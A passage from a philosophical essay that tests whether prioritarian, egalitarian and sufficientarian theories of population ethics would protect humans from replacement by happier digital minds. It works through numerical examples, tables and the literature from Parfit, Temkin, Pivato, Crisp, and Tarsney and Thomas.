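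*Asymptotic prioritarianism* puts the limit in the weighting function instead. More well-being always makes a life count for more, but its value only approaches a ceiling and never reaches it. A simple example is

g(w) = w / (w + 100)

This is the function −1/w from the earlier examples, shifted and rescaled so that it equals zero at the neutral level. A human at 100 scores 0.5, a mind at 10,000 scores 0.990 and a mind at a million scores 0.9999. No mind, however happy, can reach 1, the combined score of two humans at 100, so a single mind can outweigh one such human but not two.

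The ceiling protects the human much less when a group would replace them. Ten digital minds at 10,000 score about 9.9, compared with 0.5 for the human, so beneficent replacement still makes the world better. Their advantage is about 20 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 for a utilitarian and 100 to 1 with a square-root g. Most of the remaining advantage comes from there being ten of them. Ten minds no happier than the human would have an advantage of 10 to 1, and being a hundred times as happy only doubles it.

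The ceiling does set a minimum number of replacements. A hundred humans at 100 score 50. Fifty digital minds can never match that score, but 51 exceed it if each is above 5,000. Needing just over half as many minds as humans is unlikely to be much of an obstacle when the minds are software.

A prioritarian could lower the ceiling relative to a human life by replacing the 100 in the formula with a smaller number, h. A life with well-being h scores half the maximum.

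| Half-maximum level (h) | Ceiling, measured in humans at 100 | Value of ten minds at 10,000, as a multiple of one human's | Minds at 1 needed to outweigh one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 19.8 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 505 | 100 |

When h is 1, even the happiest possible mind is worth barely more than a human. But almost all the value of a life then comes from its first few units of well-being, so two minds with lives barely worth living are also worth more than one human. Lowering the ceiling therefore protects humans from replacement by a single very happy mind, but makes it easier to justify replacing them with several minds that have much less well-being.

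Adding a critical level stops the barely happy crowd from adding value, so critical-level asymptotic prioritarianism avoids both the monstrous and the repugnant conclusions. But it still favors replacing the human with the ten happier minds. A critical level of 25 lowers each life's score by 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the human and about 7.9 for the ten minds. A square-root prioritarian could block this swap with a critical level of 12,100, but with a ceiling and h at 100, no critical level is high enough. Without a critical level, the swap is worth about 9.4, and because it adds nine lives, a critical level can reduce that value by at most nine.

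### The price of a ceiling

The main objection to asymptotic prioritarianism is that it sometimes gives a small benefit to one being absolute priority over an enormous benefit to another. Its defenders can reply that other prioritarians accept something almost as extreme.

Most prioritarians would accept some loss of total well-being to help the worse-off. They might think it better to give 100 units of well-being to someone at 10 than 101 units to someone at 1,000, and better to give 100 units to someone at 1,000 than 101 units to someone at 100,000. *Non-trivial priority* generalises this. It holds that, for some fixed multiplier greater than one, such as 1.01, any benefit to anyone, however well off, matters more than 1.01 times as much as the same benefit to someone sufficiently better off.

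Applying this principle repeatedly leads to a much stronger one. A hundred units for the first person matter more than 101 for a second, which matter more than 102.01 for a third, and so on. After a thousand steps, the first person's 100 units matter more than about 2.1 million for the last. The chain can continue indefinitely, so non-trivial priority implies the *trade-off condition*: for any benefit to one person, and any multiple of it, there is a level of well-being so high that the benefit matters more than the multiple would for someone at that level.

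Under *absolute priority*, a person can be so well off that no benefit to them, however large, could outweigh the smaller benefit to the worse-off person. Under the trade-off condition, how well off they must be can depend on the size of the larger benefit, so we fix that size first and then find someone well off enough for it to be outweighed.

With h at 100, raising a human from 100 to 101 adds about 0.0025. A digital mind at 40,100 is so close to the ceiling that no improvement in its life could add that much. With a square-root g, a gain of just over 20 units for that mind would outweigh the human's one-unit gain.

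This implication is good for humans who already exist. It is not new, because every function in the ε family with ε above 1 has a ceiling and therefore shares it. Nebel and Stefánsson compare their calibration dilemmas to a result about risk by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that reasonable-looking caution about small sums of money commits people who maximise expected utility to unreasonable caution about large ones. Nebel and Stefánsson's argument applies to prioritarians with or without a ceiling.

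A prioritarian could avoid even the trade-off condition by choosing a function whose slope never falls below some fixed positive value, such as w + √w. But with that function, a benefit to a human at welfare level 100 would count for at most 5 per cent more than the same benefit to a digital mind, however happy the mind was.

Anyone who avoids the monstrous conclusion must accept something close to absolute priority. Suppose no monster, however happy, is better than a certain population of flourishing people. Now suppose those people become miserable enough that some monster is better, and their well-being is then restored in small steps, one person at a time. At some step, the population must go from being worse than some monster to being worse than none. That one small improvement must matter at least as much as any further improvement to the monster's life. Under asymptotic prioritarianism,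 small improvements have this priority at every level of well-being. The argument shows only that they have it at some level, but confining it to some levels would require a threshold that may be hard to justify.

### One large mind or many small ones?

How much a ceiling protects humans depends on whether the digital minds that might replace them would be few and vast or numerous and small. That depends partly on whether well-being grows faster or slower than the resources a mind needs as it gets larger. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Even if they were, the human brain's structure might not be the most efficient one, since much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

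The forum post *on moral scaling laws* sketches reasons for several views of how a mind's moral importance grows with its size, without endorsing any. If many small parts of a mind produce experience independently, its importance might grow in proportion to its size. If experience comes from interactions between different kinds of parts, importance might grow with the square of size or faster. In that case, a utilitarian might want to turn nearly all accessible matter into one huge utility monster.

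A ceiling would change that advice. Suppose a digital mind that uses one unit of resources has a well-being of 100, and that well-being grows with the square of the resources used. The table compares ways of using 100 units.

| Minds | Well-being of each | Total well-being | Square-root score | Score with a ceiling (h = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
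| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

The utilitarian prefers one giant mind, and the square-root prioritarian is indifferent. The asymptotic prioritarian prefers a hundred minds, each as happy as a human at 100. Even if well-being grew with the cube of the resources used, the minds this prioritarian prefers would be only twice that happy. If well-being grew only in proportion to resources, the asymptotic prioritarian would want the minds to be as small as possible. So even on assumptions that strongly favour giant minds, a ceiling favours a larger number of more modest digital minds, which would still replace humans whenever they needed fewer resources.

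Experts also seem to think that, at least at first, many smaller digital minds are more likely than a few with enormous capacities for welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts what share of digital minds' total welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. Some respondents thought developers would prefer many smaller systems because they are cheaper and easier to manage. Others expected welfare capacity to grow more slowly than computing power. A few thought that if such minds existed, they might account for nearly all digital welfare.

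A ceiling also works only if we can tell where one mind ends and another begins. *On moral scaling laws* raises the possibility that parts of a brain that would be conscious on their own remain conscious subjects when joined together. A giant mind might then contain an enormous number of overlapping subjects. If each had its own ceiling, the ceilings would not usefully limit what the giant mind as a whole could contribute.

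### Ceilings that depend on rank

In *Rank-additive population axiology*, Pivato (2018) studies theories that rank everyone by well-being and can apply a different weighting function at each rank. One of his axioms, "no utility monsters", requires that for any number N, some outcome is better than every outcome with only N beings, however happy they are. This rules out groups of monsters as well as single ones. Asymptotic prioritarianism satisfies the axiom because N giant minds can never outweigh 2N humans with well-being 100.

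Pivato considers it trite that a bounded function avoids utility monsters, and shows that the bounds can also vary with rank. In his example, the best-off being can contribute at most 1, the second best-off at most 2, and so on. These bounds don't protect humans, because a lone human at 100 would score almost exactly 1, while ten digital minds at 10,000 would score almost exactly 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. The axiom doesn't block replacement either, because it requires only that some larger population be better, and that population could be digital.

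Other theories in Pivato's family limit how much the number of beings can matter. *Rank-discounted* theories, which the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber developed, order beings from worst-off to best-off and give each one less weight than the one before. Suppose the first weight is 1 and each following weight is 1 per cent smaller, so the weights always add up to less than 100. Each being's well-being is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added together. Minds with a well-being of 1 then always total less than 100, so no number of them can outweigh one human at 100. But humans at 100 always total less than 10,000, so a single digital mind at 10,000 is better than any number of them.

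Combining the two limits avoids both results. If we multiply the weights by w/(w + 100), a very large human population at 100 scores almost 50, and a very large population of digital minds at 10,000 scores about 99. The digital future is still better than the human one, but no increase in the number or happiness of digital minds can make it more than about twice as good.

Oddly, the combined theory can also give almost no value to adding happier digital minds to a human population. Adding a trillion digital minds at welfare level 10,000 to ten billion humans at 100 leaves the score at almost exactly 50, because the humans occupy all the ranks with significant weight. If the humans had never existed, the same digital minds would score 99.

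*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) objects that with a discount of about this size, the well-being of anyone above rank 1,000 is almost worthless. Pivato illustrates a similar problem, which he calls excess egalitarianism. In a world where ten billion people have a well-being of 100 and fifty have 99, theories of this kind rank raising the fifty to 100 above adding a trillion people with a well-being of a million each.

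A more basic objection is that rank-dependent theories violate separability. A being's rank depends on everyone who ever lives, so we cannot work out the value of a new life without knowing how well off people were in the distant past or on other planets. Parfit objected to average utilitarianism on similar grounds, arguing that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Pivato accepts that this is a major problem. He notes that most people in history had wretched lives by modern standards, and that we don't know how many there were or how wretched their lives were. On the 1 per cent discount, those people would fill the ranks that carry significant weight, and both humans and digital minds in the future would count for almost nothing.

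Pivato prefers to treat unknown lives like any other uncertainty, by estimating how likely each possibility is and maximising expected value. He also suggests choosing functions that differ little between ranks except near the neutral level, so that it hardly matters whether someone is ranked 100th or 10,000th. But with such functions, the theory works much like ordinary prioritarianism for beings with good lives and gives humans little extra protection from happier minds.

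Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when a choice leaves enough lives unaffected, many theories that reject separability come to agree with some theory that accepts it. So if the universe already contains a very large number of other beings, a theory that seems to limit the value of numbers may, without being revised, rank our options much as an additive theory would.

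## Does valuing equality protect humans or count against them?

Egalitarians object when a human has a welfare level of 10 and a digital mind has 1,000, even if the human's life is good. One remedy is to give the human more, but the inequality would also disappear if someone made the digital mind as badly off as the human, if nobody had created the digital mind, or if the human did not exist. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to count each of these outcomes as better in one respect.

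### Transfers that lose almost everything

The simple formula from the example of Nagel's two children shows how far egalitarians would go to help the human. It takes total well-being and subtracts the gap multiplied by a weight, c. Suppose again that the digital mind gets 1,000 times as much well-being as the human from the same resources. A transfer that raises the human's well-being by one unit then lowers the digital mind's by 1,000. The total falls by 999 and the gap by 1,001, so the transfer is an improvement only if c is above about 0.998.

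Harming the digital mind for nobody's benefit becomes an improvement at almost the same value of c. Lowering the mind's well-being by one unit while the human stays at 10 reduces both the total and the gap by one, so the outcome is better overall if c is above 1. The two thresholds are close because a transfer that destroys 99.9 per cent of the well-being taken is nearly a pure loss.

Egalitarians could match any prioritarian ranking of outcomes for a fixed population by choosing a measure of inequality that gives gaps more weight when someone is very badly off. But an egalitarian who cares only about the size of the gap can hardly protect the human's share without also welcoming pointless harm to the digital mind.

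### The levelling-down objection

Parfit made the general problem famous as the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, a natural disaster that makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else must be in one way good, although nobody gains. Blinding the sighted without helping the blind would also make things in one way better. Many people find this absurd. They would presumably also find it absurd to say that a power failure was in one way good because it made blissful digital minds as badly off as humans.

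The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Parfit's distinction between two kinds of egalitarian who care about well-being as well as equality. *Strong* egalitarians think that levelling down sometimes makes an outcome better all things considered. *Moderate* egalitarians think that it always makes an outcome worse overall, because the loss of well-being outweighs the gain in equality. In the two-person formula, an egalitarian is moderate if c is below 1. The city is the better choice for Nagel's family if c is above two thirds, so a moderate egalitarian with c between two thirds and 1 can agree with Nagel.

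Moderates still accept that levelling down is better in one respect. Parfit (2012) argues that they cannot answer the objection by citing their overall verdicts, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

It is also harder to be moderate when there are more people. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that on one way of measuring inequality, the objection leaves very little weight for inequality in the overall ranking. We can see how this can happen by adding up the gaps between all pairs in the simple formula. Suppose one digital mind is happier than each of two humans. Lowering the mind by one unit reduces the total by one but the sum of the gaps by two, so c must now be below one half to avoid levelling down. That is too low to favour the city in the two-child case. With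 eight billion humans and one happier mind, c must be below one eight-billionth.

An egalitarian can avoid this by using average gaps. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a ranking of this kind:

value = total well-being − α × number of beings × average gap

The average is taken over all ordered pairs of beings, including each being paired with itself. If α is below one half, making someone better off always improves the outcome, however large the population. The examples below use α = 0.4, which gives equality strong weight but is still a moderate view in Parfit's sense.

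### Can egalitarians answer the objection?

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He does not think we should blind anyone, since equality is not all that matters. He argues that the levelling down objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, on which one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is not worse for anyone in any respect.

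Temkin's first counterexample resembles the case of the woman who can conceive now or wait. A generation can either use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have different, much better-off children a few years later. The first policy seems worse, although it is worse for nobody. Temkin thinks this shows that we must reject the Slogan or limit its scope.

A defender of the Slogan could make an exception for choices that affect who exists. Temkin therefore adds a case about justice in the afterlife, where the same people exist in both outcomes. If mass murderers fare better than saints, something seems wrong even if no saint is worse off as a result. If so, it matters that people fare well in proportion to how morally they have lived (*proportional justice*), apart from any effect on well-being. Temkin thinks equality could matter in the same way.

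This reply defeats the Slogan, but the levelling-down objection may not depend on the Slogan. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* distinguishes ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way from those that do not. One could then reject egalitarianism and still accept many ideals that conflict with the Slogan. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, reports that Parfit also finds the objection more plausible than the general principle. For example, we might be sure that blinding people does no good without having a view about saints and murderers.

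*Conditional egalitarians* try to avoid the objection by holding that equality has value only in some circumstances, for example only when someone benefits. Holtug argues that this is not a plausible reply. In *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* (2019), Segall mentions concerns that the condition is ad hoc and leads to intransitivity.

To see how intransitivity could arise, suppose a human is at 10 and a digital mind at 1,000. Moving both to 20 is better with respect to equality, because the gap closes and the human benefits. Having both at 10 seems just as good in that respect, because it is just as equal. So moving from the original outcome to both at 10 should also be better with respect to equality. But the conditional egalitarian has to deny this, because nobody benefits from that change.

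Egalitarians can instead treat equality as a matter of how we ought to act. Parfit calls people who take this view *deontic* egalitarians. They can say that we should raise the worse-off to the level of others without seeing anything good in lowering the others. Parfit cites the philosopher David Gauthier as holding a very restricted version of this view. Gauthier does not object to natural inequalities in talent, but thinks that someone distributing natural assets should perhaps give equal shares. Engineers would distribute such assets among the digital minds they design, but not between those minds and humans. And because a purely deontic view does not rank outcomes, it cannot imply that a world without humans would be worse.

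### Do prioritarians have the same problem?

Prioritarians see nothing good in levelling down, because each being's loss reduces the sum of g. People often prefer prioritarianism to egalitarianism for this reason. Temkin presents an argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson that the reason is weak. According to this argument, people who accept the Slogan should also accept that one change improves the world more than another only if it benefits people more. Prioritarians deny this, because they give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone worse off. So they, like egalitarians, think that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much people benefit.

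Persson (2008) takes the point further in *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism*, with an argument based on the average moral value of benefits. If g is the square root function, a human at 100 and a digital mind at 10,000 have a combined value of 110 from 10,100 units of well-being, or about 0.011 per unit. If the mind falls to 100, the combined value drops to 20, but the average rises to 0.1 per unit because the units lost counted least.

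Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that the argument assumes that anyone indifferent to changes in this average must also be indifferent to changes in overall prioritarian value. It is hard to see why prioritarians should accept this, since they rank outcomes by a sum, and the sum has fallen from 110 to 20. Persson's earlier argument seems stronger, though it shows only that prioritarians cannot use the Slogan against egalitarians, not that they must welcome levelling down.

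### Three worlds

In the cases so far, the human and the digital mind both exist, except in the one where nobody creates the mind. Equality has more surprising implications when we compare whole populations. Suppose resources could support any one of three worlds.

| World | Humans at 1 | Digital minds at 100 | Total well-being | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
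| Human | 100 | 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 50 | 500 | 50,050 | 125,975 | 25,000 | 0.09 |
| Digital | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 499,500 | 0 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone is equal and close to one when a single being has nearly everything. It is zero in both the all-human world and the all-digital world, because everyone within each world is equally well off. A world containing both groups is unequal because the digital minds are happier. An egalitarian can therefore object to starting the replacement, but has to count finishing it as an improvement in equality.

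Giving equality more weight does not protect humans from replacement. With α at 0.4, the human world scores 100, the mixed world 46,450 and the digital world 100,000. If we instead subtract c times the sum of all gaps, the mixed world falls below the human world once c exceeds about 0.02, but the digital world still scores 100,000. So an egalitarian who ranks the mixed world below the human world should still rank the digital world, which has no humans, above both.

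Redistribution, like replacement, could make the mixed world equal. If well-being could move from the digital minds to the humans without loss, everyone could be at 91. Egalitarians usually want this sort of change. Huemer observes that when they think about rich and poor, they do not typically feel that things would be better if the poor did not exist.

Huemer makes this observation after comparing two worlds. In the first, a million people are at welfare level 101. In the second, the same people are at 102 and another million are at 1. He thinks the second is better, since its original inhabitants gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Suppose the original inhabitants are digital minds and the newcomers are humans. With α at 0.4, the egalitarian formula gives the first world a value of 101 million and the second only 62.6 million. The formula therefore implies that it would be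 better if the humans never existed, even though their existence benefits the digital minds.

Huemer acknowledges that egalitarians may give little weight to comparisons between populations of different sizes. They could say that inequality is bad only among beings who exist in both outcomes. That would remove the egalitarian case against the remaining humans, but also the egalitarian objection to creating happier minds beside them.

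The usual levelling-down objection also fails when the outcomes being compared contain different beings. Petersen, in *Egalitarianism and Repugnant Conclusions*, compares a population of very happy people, one of whom is happier than the rest, with an equally large population of different people who all have lives barely worth living. Egalitarians have to say that the second is better in one respect, because it is more equal. Nobody in the second population is worse off than they would have been, and Petersen thinks its members benefit from existing. He therefore proposes an *impersonal* levelling-down objection, which does not require anyone to be worse off. An engineer who created a thousand equally dull minds instead of a thousand blissful ones whose happiness varied slightly would not have harmed any of them, but it is hard to see what would be good about the choice.

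### Does inequality ease as humans become a minority?

The three worlds are the beginning, middle and end of a process in which ten digital minds replace each human. Whether inequality gets worse during this process depends on how we measure it. Temkin raised a similar question about a sequence of worlds, and Arrhenius (2013) uses that sequence to test several measures of inequality in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*. Each world contains a thousand people, each at one of two levels of wellbeing. In the first world, 999 people are better off and one is worse off. The better-off group shrinks until only one person is better off in the last world.

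Temkin thinks of inequality in terms of complaints. If each worse-off person has a complaint for everyone who is better off, there are 999 complaints in the first world, 250,000 in the middle one and 999 in the last. Inequality then gets worse until the groups are the same size, and lessens afterwards. An egalitarian might instead focus on how much each worse-off person has to complain about. The first world is then the worst, because its only worse-off person has all 999 complaints.

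Replacement runs through a similar sequence in the opposite direction, except that the population grows.

| Humans replaced | Humans left | Digital minds | Complaints per human | Complaints in total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 10 | 990 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 9,000 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 25,000 | 0.09 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 900 | 9,000 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 1 | 990 | 990 | 990 | 0.001 |
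| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | None | 0 | 0 |

Inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, is highest after the first swap, when ten minds have most of the well-being, and falls with every later swap. The total number of complaints peaks halfway. Each remaining human's complaints keep growing until the last human is gone. On that last measure, egalitarians would worry most about a lone human among 990 blissful minds, but they would find no inequality once that human was gone.

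When α is 0.4 in the formula, equality counts against each of the first 24 swaps and in favour of each of the other 76. It therefore protects humans only until about a quarter of them have been replaced, and then counts against them. A utilitarian values every swap at 999. An egalitarian using this formula values the first swap at only about 280, because it introduces inequality, and the last at about 1,078, because it removes the inequality that remains.

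### When equality is good as well as inequality bad

Most egalitarians hold that inequality is bad but equality is neutral. On this view, called *negative egalitarianism*, the human and digital worlds are equally good with respect to equality. Arrhenius instead proposes *positive egalitarianism*, on which unequal relations make a population worse and equal relations make it better. The digital world is then better in this respect too, because it has 499,500 equal pairs and the human world has only 4,950.

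Arrhenius supports his proposal with cases in which better-off people join a population. Suppose one person is at 10 and another at 20. Adding a third person at 20 seems to make things worse with respect to equality, because it adds a second unequal relation and only one equal relation. But if we add 998 people at 20, almost everyone is equal, and Arrhenius thinks the result is better than the original pair. The Gini coefficient falls in both cases, and the number of complaints rises in both, so neither measure matches both judgments.

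A positive egalitarian can accept both verdicts. If each equal pair scores 1 and each unequal pair scores −λ, both verdicts hold for any λ between 1 and about 500. The same scoring ranks the unequal mixed world above the perfectly equal human world if λ is below about 4.8. Arrhenius accepts that egalitarians should sometimes prefer an unequal population to a perfectly equal one, because a larger population can contain many more equal relations.

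Digital minds would form relations of equality unusually easily. Two humans almost never have exactly equal lives, and Arrhenius suggests that rough equality might also have positive value: perhaps welfare levels of 9 and 10 are close enough to count as good, 8 and 10 are neutral, and 5 and 10 are bad. Identical copies of a program running in identical conditions would be exactly equal, even without this allowance. Each time the number of copies doubled, the number of equal pairs would roughly quadruple.

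Segall raises two objections to positive egalitarianism. The first is that it supports creating people whose lives are equally horrible. A thousand copies of a tormented mind would contain as many equal pairs as the digital world above. Arrhenius mentions the option of giving equality no positive value below the neutral level. Segall considers a version on which equality has no value there at all, and replies that if two people were at −10 and −2, there would then be no egalitarian reason to raise the first to −2, which seems deeply implausible.

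Segall's second objection is that for any population of equally happy people, positive egalitarians prefer some much larger population whose members are all equally well off at a much lower level. Ten thousand digital minds at welfare level 1 form about 50 million equal pairs, about a hundred times as many as a thousand minds at level 100.

Positive egalitarians can answer that such populations are better only in equality, and that the loss of well-being can outweigh this. They can also cap the value of equal relations at low levels, or hold that equality matters more among people who are better off. Segall argues that both changes are worse than the problems they are meant to solve. Neither would help the humans in the three worlds, because the digital minds are equal at 100 and the humans only at 1.

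Creating equal people may also fail to address the concern that makes people egalitarians. Segall credits the philosopher Julia Mosquera with first discussing the asymmetry between eliminating inequalities and creating individuals who are equal. Someone can want existing humans and digital minds to be equals without seeing any reason to create a thousand new equals. But an egalitarian who gives no value to new equal relations returns to negative egalitarianism, on which completing the replacement still removes the inequality.

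### Everyone else who has ever lived

The digital world is perfectly equal only if we ignore everyone outside it. Parfit thinks that if inequality is bad in itself, this naturally applies to everyone who ever lives, so it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. Roughly a hundred billion humans have already lived. Removing the last humans would not remove the inequality between those people and the digital minds, and each new blissful mind would be better off than nearly all the humans who have lived.

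The result from Tarsney and Thomas about choices that leave most lives unaffected also covers many egalitarian theories. Suppose a thousand new minds join a *background population* of a trillion beings, which is the same whatever we choose. Almost all the gaps that the newcomers create are gaps between them and the background, so the gaps among the newcomers hardly matter. For the formula with α, each life then contributes an amount that depends only on its own level and on the background:

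contribution of a life at w = w − 2α × (average distance between w and the levels in the background) + α × (average gap within the background)

Adding up these contributions gives a form of prioritarianism. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for a wide range of theories that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average well-being. The presence of digital minds then no longer affects how much a human life adds.

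The value each life adds depends on how well off the background population is. For simplicity, suppose that this population is very large, that everyone in it is equally well off, and that α is 0.4.

| World | No background | Background at 0 | Background at 50 | Background at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 20 | −3,820 | −79,820 |
| Mixed | 46,450 | 10,010 | 28,090 | −349,910 |
| Digital | 100,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | −620,000 |

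If the background is at zero, every life worth living contributes a fifth of its well-being, and the ranking matches a total utilitarian's. The first and last swaps are both worth about 200. Equality no longer gives any special reason to remove the last humans or any reason to spare the first ones.

If the background is at 50, each human makes the world worse and each digital mind makes it better. A unit of well-being for a human then counts nine times as much as a unit for a digital mind, which is the strongest priority that α = 0.4 allows. This priority is far too weak to justify taking 1,000 units from a digital mind for each unit a human gains, which would require α to be above 0.499.

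The human world ranks best only when the background is at 1,000, and only because it adds the fewest lives. With that background, adding any life below about 444 makes things worse, so a world with neither humans nor digital minds would be better still.

Tarsney and Thomas think the actual background probably consists mainly of either small animals with short lives, whose average well-being is close to zero and perhaps negative, or members of advanced alien civilisations, whose well-being could be at almost any level. The column for a background at zero approximates the first possibility.

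Some theories about relative position have different implications. Tarsney and Thomas show that rank-discounted utilitarianism with a constant percentage discount comes to give the worse-off absolute priority. It also implies that, in some circumstances, adding one excellent life that falls just short of the best lives in the background makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate. They call this the *Snobbish Conclusion* and think it is crazy. The added life could be that of a happy human born into a universe full of slightly happier minds.

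An egalitarian might try to exclude the background by counting only beings whom our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who accept such a theory and have the same information can frustrate each other's aims because they act at different times. Much of the near-future population may still belong to the background, because most choices barely change how many wild animals will live at each level of well-being over the next century. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of mammals alone at a trillion or more.

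How much Tarsney and Thomas's result matters for replacement depends on how many digital minds would be created. They estimate that more than 600 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even if each counted for only a fiftieth as much as a human, these mammals would far outnumber the minds that a company might create in the near future. But an interstellar civilisation of 10⁵² lives, which Tarsney and Thomas mention as a possibility, would vastly outnumber the mammals. In that case, the background population would be large enough for the result to apply only if many beings live in parts of the universe that nobody from Earth can reach. They consider this plausible, since the whole universe seems to be at least a hundred times as large as the part we could reach, but they are much less confident about it. If the rest of the universe is empty, the gaps between humans and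 digital minds still matter, and egalitarians keep their extra reason to complete the replacement once humans are a small minority.

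## Would a guarantee of "enough" protect humans better?

Unlike egalitarians, sufficientarians object to the gap between a human and a blissful digital mind only if the human doesn't have enough. They therefore have no reason to want the last humans gone merely because digital minds are happier. Their view also seems to guarantee humans a minimum, however many happier minds there are.

### Three ways to care about having enough

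The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea prominent in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). In *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (2021), Bossert, Cato and Kamaga describe his view as the claim that we should maximise the number of people whose well-being is above the threshold. This *headcount* version gives no weight to a gain that leaves someone below the threshold, however badly off they are.

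Under a *shortfall* version, the goal is to minimize the sum of everyone's shortfalls below the threshold. If the threshold is 50, a human at 40 has a shortfall of 10, and anyone at 50 or more has none. Partial improvements now count, but a one-unit gain matters as much for someone at 49 as for someone at 10.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, defends the version on which priority below the threshold is absolute, and he considers utilitarianism a plausible view above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses this with two scores, where T is the threshold:

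first score = g(the smaller of w₁ and T) + … + g(the smaller of w_N and T)

second score = (the larger of w₁ and T) + … + (the larger of w_N and T)

The first score counts well-being only up to the threshold, and the second counts only well-being above it. The outcome with the higher first score is better, and the second score only breaks ties.

The table shows which of two benefits each version prefers when T is 50 and g is the square root.

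| Benefit to one human | Alternative benefit to digital minds | Headcount | Shortfall | Crisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 41 | Ten minds, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Indifferent | Human | Human |
| 40 to 50 | Ten minds, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Human | Human | Human |
| 20 to 45 | One mind, 49 to 50 | Digital mind | Human | Human |
| 40 to 50 | A thousand minds, 40 to 49 | Human | Digital minds | Digital minds |
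| 40 to 50 | A thousand minds, 40 to 50 | Digital minds | Digital minds | Digital minds |

On Crisp's view, the human in the first row would still take priority if there were a trillion happy digital minds instead of ten. Prioritarianism doesn't guarantee this, because even at ε = 2, large enough gains to seven minds at 10,000 would outweigh the human's one-unit gain.

But this protects the human only against minds that already have enough. A thousand digital minds at 40 have the same kind of claim as the human, and there are more of them. Even minds that are better off than the human can outweigh the human's claim if there are enough of them. If g is the square root function, raising eleven minds from 49 to 50 counts for more than raising the human from 40 to 50.

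Crisp considers a similar problem, in which we can either release one person from a torture chamber or relieve the migraines of several thousand people just below the threshold. He replies that his principle doesn't fix the weights, so we could give the size of a benefit enough weight to favor the person being tortured. This might protect a human who is far worse off than a crowd of digital minds, but not one who is only as badly off as they are.

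### A floor, and everything above it

Crisp's argument for a threshold starts from a case set in Beverly Hills. Ten rich people have a well-being of 80 and ten thousand super-rich people have 90, and we can give fine wine to one group or the other. Crisp finds it absurd to give the rich priority here, even if the two groups are the same size and would enjoy the wine equally. He explains this by imagining an impartial spectator who puts themselves in everyone's place and feels compassion for those who are badly off. For people above some level of well-being, the spectator feels only ordinary benevolence.

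A human at 60 and a digital mind at 10,000 then both have more than enough, like the rich and the super-rich. If the digital mind gets 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources, the human should have exactly enough and the digital mind should have the rest. Bossert and colleagues note that when the population is fixed and there is enough for everyone, views of this kind amount to utilitarianism with a floor. They cite experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which this combination got more support than plain utilitarianism or maximising the level of the worst-off.

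We can compare the floor with strong prioritarianism, using the earlier model in which a human gets one unit of well-being from each unit of resources. If the threshold is 50 units of well-being and the population is one human and a million digital minds, giving everyone enough takes 50,050 units of resources.

| Total resources | Human's well-being with a floor of 50 | Human's well-being at ε = 2 |
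|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 32 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50 | 32,000 |

The floor protects the human much better when resources are modest. But if the economy then grows ten thousandfold, the human gains nothing more under the floor, while at ε = 2 the human's well-being grows in proportion.

### When there is not quite enough

The word "guarantee" is misleading, because these theories do not require that everyone have enough no matter what that requires. In the same example, giving a human enough takes 50 units of resources, and giving a digital mind enough takes 0.05. If total resources were 50,000 instead of 50,050, an equal division of well-being would leave everyone at 49.95, just short of the threshold.

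None of the three versions has to recommend that. Someone who minimises total shortfall would give the human nothing and bring all million digital minds up to 50, because each unit of resources reduces the minds' shortfall by 1,000 and the human's by only one. The headcount version gives the same result, because giving the human enough would leave a thousand digital minds without enough. Under Crisp's version, the human gets practically nothing if g is a square root, and about 1.6 if ε = 2 below the threshold.

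So the human can lose almost everything because of a shortage of a tenth of 1 per cent. This resembles the basic income fund, where money went further when spent on digital minds. Absolute priority over happy minds does not help the human, who is competing with other beings that would otherwise lack enough. If people keep creating minds that need support, they will eventually cause such a shortage.

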